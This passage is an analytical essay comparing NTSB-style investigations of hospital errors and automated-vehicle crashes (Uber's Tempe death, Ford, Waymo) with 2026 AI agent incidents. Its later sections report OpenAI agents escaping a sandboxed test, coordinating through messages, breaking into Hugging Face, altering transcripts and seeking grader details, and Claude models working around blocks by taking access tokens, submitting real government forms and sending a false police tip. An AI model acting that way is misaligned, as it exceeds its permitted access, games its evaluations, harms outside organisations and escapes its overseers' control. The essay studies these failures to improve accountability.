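The House referred the 2024 bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and it went no further (LegiScan, *National Patient Safety Board Act of 2024*, 2024). It expired with that Congress in January 2025, when Burgess also retired, and the proposal does not seem to have progressed since.

### Why medicine is harder to investigate than aviation

Rodwin and colleagues (2020) combined studies of hospital deaths and estimated that about 22,000 deaths a year in the United States are preventable. That is about 17 times the number of new domestic cases of all kinds that the NTSB has each year. Campaigners for the board often cite an estimate that medical errors kill more than 250,000 Americans a year, but that figure was scaled up from a few small studies, and many researchers think it is far too high. In England, staff report more than two million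 patient safety incidents a year, and the government planned for HSIB to investigate 30 a year.

A national investigator therefore can't look at every hospital accident the way the NTSB looks at every airline accident. It has to choose a few representative cases and leave the rest to hospitals, so the quality of hospitals' own root cause analysis will matter a great deal however good the national body is.

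Causes are also more local in hospitals than in aviation. Boeing 737-9s are built to one design, so after a discovery about one door plug, every operator knew what to inspect. Two hospitals may differ in their layout, staffing, software and habits, and a fix that works in one can fail in the other. But the heparin vials were the same in Indianapolis and Los Angeles, and senior doctors anywhere can lose track of time and ignore a nurse. National investigation is probably most useful for shared products and for patterns of behavior found everywhere.

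Patients are usually ill before anything goes wrong, so it is harder to tell whether an error or the disease harmed them. When an airliner hits a mountain, the flight recorders will show whether it was working properly beforehand. Harmer was investigating the death of a healthy patient in a well-known type of emergency with clear guidelines, and he still could not be sure that better care would have saved her.

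Lawsuits affect what hospitals write down. The NHS in England pays about £3 billion a year for clinical negligence. In the United States, state laws generally keep a hospital's internal reviews out of malpractice suits, and a 2005 federal law protects the safety analyses that hospitals share with approved organizations. These protections encourage staff to be frank by keeping the analysis confidential, so a pharmacist who can read the NTSB's full report on a crash probably can't read another hospital's root cause analysis of a heparin overdose.

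Operating rooms usually have no equivalent of the cockpit voice recorder. Monitors may store a patient's heart rate and oxygen level, but not what the staff said to each other. Investigators had to reconstruct the 20 minutes in Elaine Bromiley's case from notes and the memories of people who had lost track of time. Some hospitals have begun recording sound and video during operations. Surgeons may accept this more readily if the law protects the recordings as firmly as it protects cockpit audio.

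## The Uber test-car death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Unlike most operating rooms, the car recorded nearly everything, including what its sensors detected, how the software responded and where the employee was looking. NTSB investigators used these records to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

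### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used data from these sensors to detect objects, label each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", predict its path, and plan a route around it.

In systems of this kind, a trained model usually assigns the labels. Engineers give the software many labeled examples, and it adjusts itself until its answers mostly match the labels, so they don't write a rule for what a bicycle looks like. When the software gets a label wrong, an investigator can't find out why by reading a line of code.

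Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on the object's label. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it, and that an object labeled "other" would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg; the car is going 44 mph |
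| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | A one-second pause in braking begins |
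| 1 | | | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The pause ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position shows no movement, so the software often predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for a second reading, the software predicted that she would move along the lane with the traffic.

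Labeling the victim a pedestrian might not have been enough either, because Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. The software could predict such a crossing only if it classified someone as a pedestrian long enough to measure their movement. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

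### The pause before braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The company limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared, though the car could brake at about 9 on that road. When an emergency required more than the limit, the software delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over.

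After that second, the car would have braked if braking within the limit could still have prevented the collision. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for them to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

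Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, reproduced the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo, which either stopped in time or slowed significantly. The unmodified car would therefore probably have done better than Uber's version. After the crash, Uber solved the interference by changing its radar's frequency.

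### The operator and the company

Uber banned phones and required operators to watch the road with their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Police obtained records showing that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she looked down toward where she had put the phone 34% of the time. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but her account was inconsistent with the tablet's log. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

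The NTSB then asked why the operator had stopped paying attention. People monitor automation badly, and the less often it fails, the worse they become at noticing when it does. Researchers call this automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Over about ten months the company had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule; it fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It said a new tablet made the second person's note-taking easy enough for the driver, and that the change let it run more cars. The division had no safety manager, so its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management,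 did the job.

Nobody outside Uber was checking these decisions. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with a person inside. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one by the time of the report, while California alone had issued permits to 62 companies.

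### Should the operator have come first?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency, and it attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. It also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona by providing insufficient oversight.

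This order is defensible because the operator knowingly broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of crash, and she could probably have avoided the collision by looking up a few seconds earlier. In a statement attached to the report, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg agreed with the Board but called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He criticized Uber and NHTSA as well as the operator.

But the same test applies to Uber's choices. Leaving Volvo's automatic braking on would probably have prevented the death or made the impact much less severe, and a second operator might well have noticed the phone. The NTSB wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation, so it is odd to put one operator's failure to monitor ahead of Uber's decision to rely on that monitoring. In the door plug case, the Board named Boeing's failure to train and supervise its workers as the probable cause, rather than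 the missing bolts.

The order matters less in the rest of the report. Eleven of the 19 findings concern Uber's technology or management, and none of the six recommendations asks operators to pay more attention. Still, most people read only the probable cause, which here gives the part of the explanation least useful for preventing another crash.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors decided separately whether to bring criminal charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for charging Uber. That office had taken over the question of the company's liability because prosecutors in the county where the crash happened had a potential conflict of interest. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

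The federal ban on using NTSB reports in lawsuits does not cover criminal trials, so an operator who might face charges has good reason to be careful in an interview. Investigators were fortunate to have recordings that did not depend on the Tempe operator's account.

### Why the method worked

The logs were unusually complete. Uber cooperated as a party to the investigation, supplying data from the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had detected. Volvo was also a party, and the car's factory-fitted recorders had separately stored some of the same measurements, so investigators could check Uber's figures for speed and movement. They could not check the object labels this way because only Uber's system had recorded them.

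A test at the scene showed that a driver could have seen Herzberg earlier than video from the car suggests. In the video, she appears out of the dark about two seconds before impact. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car toward an officer in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators who were there found that the streetlights lit the crossing adequately.

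Investigators also had only one crash to explain, and they could do so without finding out why the trained model had failed to recognize Herzberg. The report does not analyze the training data or how the model arrived at its labels. One passage attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk, but this explains little, because the report indicates elsewhere that the software could recognize pedestrians away from crosswalks.

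The NTSB treated such mistakes as expected in a system under development and asked what Uber had done to make them survivable. It found the answers in rules that engineers had written and could describe, such as discarding an object's past positions or pausing for a second before braking. Examining those rules was enough for a car, which can brake without identifying exactly what is in the road, but it may not be enough when the failure is an AI agent's own choice of action.

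### What happened to the recommendations

Uber fixed many of the problems before the report came out. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it used two operators, a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away, and a top speed of 25 mph. The software now kept an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and it no longer paused before braking. According to Uber's own simulation, the newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

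The NTSB's one recommendation to Uber was to finish building a safety management system. Uber expected the work to take until 2024. It sold its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora, in January 2021.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the safety assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. NHTSA had not made them compulsory by early 2025, when it proposed a new voluntary review program. In 2021, however, it had ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance.

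The NTSB also asked Arizona to require testers to submit an application with a plan for managing risk, and to have experts review it. When the report came out, other companies could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania had published guidance for testers in July 2018, more than a year before the NTSB made its recommendations, and state officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced it.

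### Tesla and Ford

Most of the NTSB's other investigations of vehicle automation have involved driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot was in use in crashes at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. The NTSB included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of both crashes. After Williston, it asked six manufacturers to improve how they detect when drivers stop paying attention, and most replied with plans.

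Tesla was a less cooperative party than Uber. Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The NTSB removed Tesla from that investigation after the company publicly released information about the crash, though Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

Two crashes in early 2024 involved BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. In both, a Ford traveling at more than 70 mph at night hit stationary vehicles, and neither the driver nor the car braked. One person died in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Newsday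 reported in March 2026 that this driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, with no trial date set.

Ford's camera warned drivers who looked away from the road for five seconds, but a brief glance at the road restarted the count, so a driver could look away for most of a trip without a warning. The camera also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control did not slow for vehicles that had been stationary since the sensors first detected them, because Ford worried about false alarms, much as Uber had.

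The Board again put the drivers first in both probable causes. That order is easier to defend here than in Tempe, because the drivers were not employees whom Ford could supervise, and one was drunk. The Board also found that Ford contributed to the Philadelphia crash by failing to make its speed-limiting feature work properly with BlueCruise.

The evidence was poorer than in Tempe. None of the Fords' recorders stored whether the speed-limiting feature was on, or what speed limit it had detected. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require cars with such systems to record more about them and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. It also asked Ford to change its camera so that it counts repeated short distractions.

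### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. In Austin, Texas, its taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. No one was hurt, but the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026, with Waymo and the school district as parties. The district has video from its bus cameras, so Waymo does not control all the evidence.

One case shows why the cause may not be only in the software. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo taxi stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary. CBS News' *NTSB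 opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the NTSB expected to need 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can enforce vehicle safety standards and act on defects. It had opened a defect investigation earlier, in October 2025, after a media report of a similar incident in Atlanta that September. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that it said it had already installed.

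The violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA got a fix within two months, much faster than the NTSB could have, but a software update alone can't correct a remote worker's wrong answer.

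Both agencies are also investigating a Waymo taxi that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The figure for the human driver comes from Waymo's own model, which takes the car's initial speed as given, although NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars should behave near schools at drop-off time, including how fast they should go.

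## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps, and it intended to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Without being told to, hundreds of them escaped, worked together, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They copied some of its private code and obtained credentials for its internal systems.

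Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had to explain the agents' choices, whereas the NTSB could explain the Tempe crash without knowing why the car's model had mislabeled a pedestrian. OpenAI had built the agents and held nearly all the evidence. No US agency investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates crashes, so OpenAI investigated itself and decided which outsiders could examine the evidence.

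### Two months of warning signs

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training start leaving messages for each other on an internal OpenAI service |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission |
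| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cyberattack test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of it and shuts it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt service |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
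| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another alert sounds, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had not noticed the agents' behavior for weeks, but the company later said that some of them had. One team saw the messages about two weeks after they began, and the staff who investigated the June 27 alert also saw them. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about them. The engineers at Babcock & Wilcox who understood the 1977 valve failure at Davis-Besse had similar trouble getting their warning to people who could act on it.

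OpenAI was quick once it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already shut the agents out a week earlier.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing, according to Fortune (2026). That was reasonable so early, and the NTSB would not have answered such questions either. The next day the company promised a technical report and said that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

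The August report blames a combination of the test, the models' training and missing safeguards. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work on a problem, the more likely they were to look for a way around it.

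OpenAI traced these habits to training. Some agents had cheated on training tasks and been rewarded for the result, which made later cheating more likely. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, and it thinks they carried this over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. During the attack, some agents adopted goals that other agents passed to them.

OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it puts around its public products, partly to measure the models' full abilities. It also had a system that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the system after it knew what to look for. Staff had also let the test continue after the June 27 alert, two weeks before the break-in.

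The planned changes include:

- several independent barriers between the tests and the internet, so that one failure does not let an agent out;
- automated reading of the reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or testing;
- a rule that staff pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false;
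- training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken, and teaches them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents;
- clearer rules on which teams must hear about a problem and who can stop a test.

In the ranking that Veterans Affairs hospitals use, the barriers would count as a strong action and the clearer rules as a weak one. The 30-minute rule may be more useful than it looks, because it reverses the default that applied on June 27, when somebody would have had to make the case for stopping.

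The report gives much less detail about OpenAI's own decisions. It covers the June 27 advice in one sentence, gives no reason for it, and does not explain why the sighting in May went no further. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered a faster response and said it was still reviewing how it had handled them. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, but OpenAI's outside lawyers had brought it in to assist them, not to report to the public.

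### Three outsiders and six days

OpenAI also let in investigators from two nonprofits: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they are unusually open about the terms they worked under.

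On July 29 the two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. These resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such cases. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the test had contributed.

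OpenAI set the dates as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the evidence came from July 7 or later. Those dates left out the warning signs in May and the six days after the attack, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own network. The agreement also excluded the safeguards, the company's response, its planned fixes, and how the behavior had arisen in training.

The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. The first visit was supposed to be the only one, but the evidence was incomplete and OpenAI invited them back twice. They worked mainly from transcripts, which record an agent's actions and, in this case, its written reasoning.

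| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full record of messages arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | Explanations of how it had selected the data | The transcripts covered a minority of the agents' activity, which OpenAI later put at about 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | They now had more than 90% of the activity |

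Before the second visit, they had told OpenAI that it could either supply much more data or let them go ahead and describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to let them go ahead, saying that the larger set would take substantial extra time to assemble. It produced most of that data only after they warned in their next draft that they might be missing important events. The prospect of that warning being published may have helped pressure OpenAI to hand over the data, much as a subpoena helps the NTSB obtain evidence.

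In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check how complete this collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found a probable match for 99. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators never had access to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the test with different instructions, for example, to see whether the agents behaved better. They could read the reasons the agents had written down but could not test whether those were the real ones.

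Even so, their account adds to OpenAI's and partly contradicts it. About 1,200 agents used the messages and 700 joined the attack. Many recognized that it was outside their task. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, and only a handful that considered it.

OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in mainly as an attempt to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. The agents had already worked out the hidden codes but expected a grader to check how they had done it. OpenAI was not running that check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' motive to find out how they would be scored.

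ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, yet OpenAI's models had solved all but 22%. Either the estimate is too high, or models had been getting some correct answers in unintended ways before anyone noticed.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Three people could not read them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for this, and METR took no other payment.

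The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and Wijk called their analysis "very credulous", according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. In one case, an agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

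The human investigators made mistakes too. One word that recurred in the messages was usually the name of an agent that had been assigning much of the work, but until their last visit they thought it meant a phase of some project.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of assistant because it was also the second model in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but acknowledged that they could not rule it out. A model from another company would not have taken part in the attack, but OpenAI might not have let it read the data. The agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had seen to do this affected the logs its own monitors use.

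Albergotti (2026), a columnist at Semafor, argued in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the case had tested whether people can use AI against rogue AI, and that the idea "came up short". That conclusion seems too strong. The investigators thought a careful person with enough time would have made few of these errors, but that the job would have been impossible in six days without AI. The NTSB usually takes more than a year, and with that much time the investigators could have checked far more of the AI's work by hand.

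### How the terms compare with the NTSB's

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for investigating | Federal law | OpenAI's invitation |
| Scope | The NTSB decides | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on the questions |
| Getting evidence | Subpoenas, and tests of any component | Requests, which OpenAI could turn down |
| Time | 12–24 months | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to publication |
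| Others in the fact-finding | Rival companies, unions and agencies | None |
| The company's comments | On the facts, plus its own analysis in the public docket | On whole drafts, in private |
| Control over the text | The Board | OpenAI could remove nonpublic information |
| Published evidence | A docket | Excerpts in the report |
| Funding | Congress | No fee, but free computing credits |
| Result | Probable cause and recommendations | Preliminary answers to seven questions |

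Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Britain's rail investigators also let companies comment on a draft. METR used the credits to read OpenAI's own data and would have had little other use for them.

OpenAI's right to redact is more serious. It could not remove the general terms of the work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This statement is useful, but readers have to trust it. The NTSB also withholds some evidence, such as cockpit audio, but the airline does not choose what the NTSB withholds.

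OpenAI also kept control of its publicity. It presented its version of events at Black Hat, a security conference, before the independent report was ready, and published its own report on the same day as the independent one. OpenAI's report drew on the outside investigators' work, but they had not seen it in advance. By contrast, Boeing lost its access to information in the door plug case because of a few remarks to reporters.

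The limits on scope hurt the investigation most. The outsiders could study the agents but not the company, so the only public account of the June 27 decision is OpenAI's. By contrast, when the NTSB investigated Uber, more than half its findings were about the company's technology and management.

### A voluntary precedent

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but that they stood by their conclusions. NTSB investigators don't face this pressure, because a company like Boeing can't refuse an investigation.

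OpenAI's defense is that it did not have to let anyone in. A spokesperson told the press that the company had supported publication, that the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry", and that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. The investigators also praised the precedent. They had seen more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI had extended their access when they said the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI would probably have done less if it had only wanted to look cooperative.

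Redwood's own chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told The New York Times, in the article that The Indian Express republished, that the investigation had covered only a small part of the events and arguably not the most important part. He thought the takeover of OpenAI's own network was probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that trade secrets prevent proper access, since outside assessors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems. The comparison is fair, but regulators in those industries can require access. Several members of Congress have bills that would introduce some compulsion for AI, and one cited this incident.

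In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency", including the release of details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The August reports partly met this request, but they contain only excerpts from the transcripts, so other researchers can't check the analysis against the full transcripts, as they could with an NTSB docket.

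### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the company gave the reason as "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni described a similar conversation and denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

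OpenAI suspected the three of giving an outside safety researcher information about the internal designs of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to the outside researcher to disappear. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what they had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

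The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that firings like theirs were discouraging open discussion. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and suggested that clear written rules would be an early test.

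The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may have good legal reasons not to describe an employee's misconduct, and an employee could use disappearing messages either to leak information or out of ordinary caution. The suspected leak also concerned model designs, and nobody has shown that it was connected to what Korbak told METR about Hugging Face.

The firings may make employees less willing to talk in the next investigation, whoever is right. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In the Potomac case, an FAA specialist would not speak to the NTSB until her retirement was final, even though the NTSB has legal authority. Companies that join an NTSB investigation sign a promise to withhold nothing relevant, so an engineer who answers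 a question is doing what the employer agreed to do. Employees who talk to METR have only their company's permission, and the limits of that permission are now in dispute at OpenAI.

Outside access has continued. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said that OpenAI had again redacted some of the findings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. It told its employees to share information with the METR staff, except in certain categories, including model architectures, the subject of the suspected leak at OpenAI.

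## Anthropic's visa applications and how an AI agent's error is traced

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One model had submitted a real government form when its task was to fill in a practice copy. Another had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter stopped it before detectives saw it. The State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's live website, none of which were processed. These near misses are much simpler than the attack on Hugging Face, so they make it easier to follow how an investigator might trace an AI agent's error to its causes.

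### From event to notification

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organizations involved, partly because they asked not to be named. Most of the dates therefore come from the agencies. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) gives the State Department's dates, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the police department's. The Federal Trade Commission said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

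| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 in August 2025, one in May 2026 | July 18, 2026 |
| Anthropic finds it | Late September 2026 | September 28, 2026 |
| Anthropic tells the agency | October 8, 2026 | October 7, 2026 |

HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates the 19 applications to August 2026 instead. The department heard about them within about two months if that date is right, or after about 14 months if the earlier one is. The earlier date is somewhat more credible because PJ Media attributes it to a department official.

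The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so a stricter reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by a week or so at most.

Unlike airliner crashes, Anthropic's incidents were not immediately obvious, so the company had to search for them. On July 23, it began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organizations' systems. The search missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that batch in August while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the OpenAI agents.

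Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found no other incidents as serious as the first four. Anthropic next looked for milder cases, and this wider review found most of the cases that the company disclosed in October. Gathering the files for METR's investigation had thus improved the evidence before the investigation began.

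### The causes Anthropic named

According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. In one test, a university's public analysis tool returned an error. Claude Mythos Preview found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and ran its calculation on the university's server. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to work out where a photograph was taken. It could not click through a local government's property map, so it took access tokens from the site's settings file and queried the map's server directly.

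A Russian article, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), compares this pattern to reward hacking, in which a model meets the formal test of success in a way its developers did not intend. It also reports Anthropic's warning that a model's explanations are not reliable evidence of its motives.

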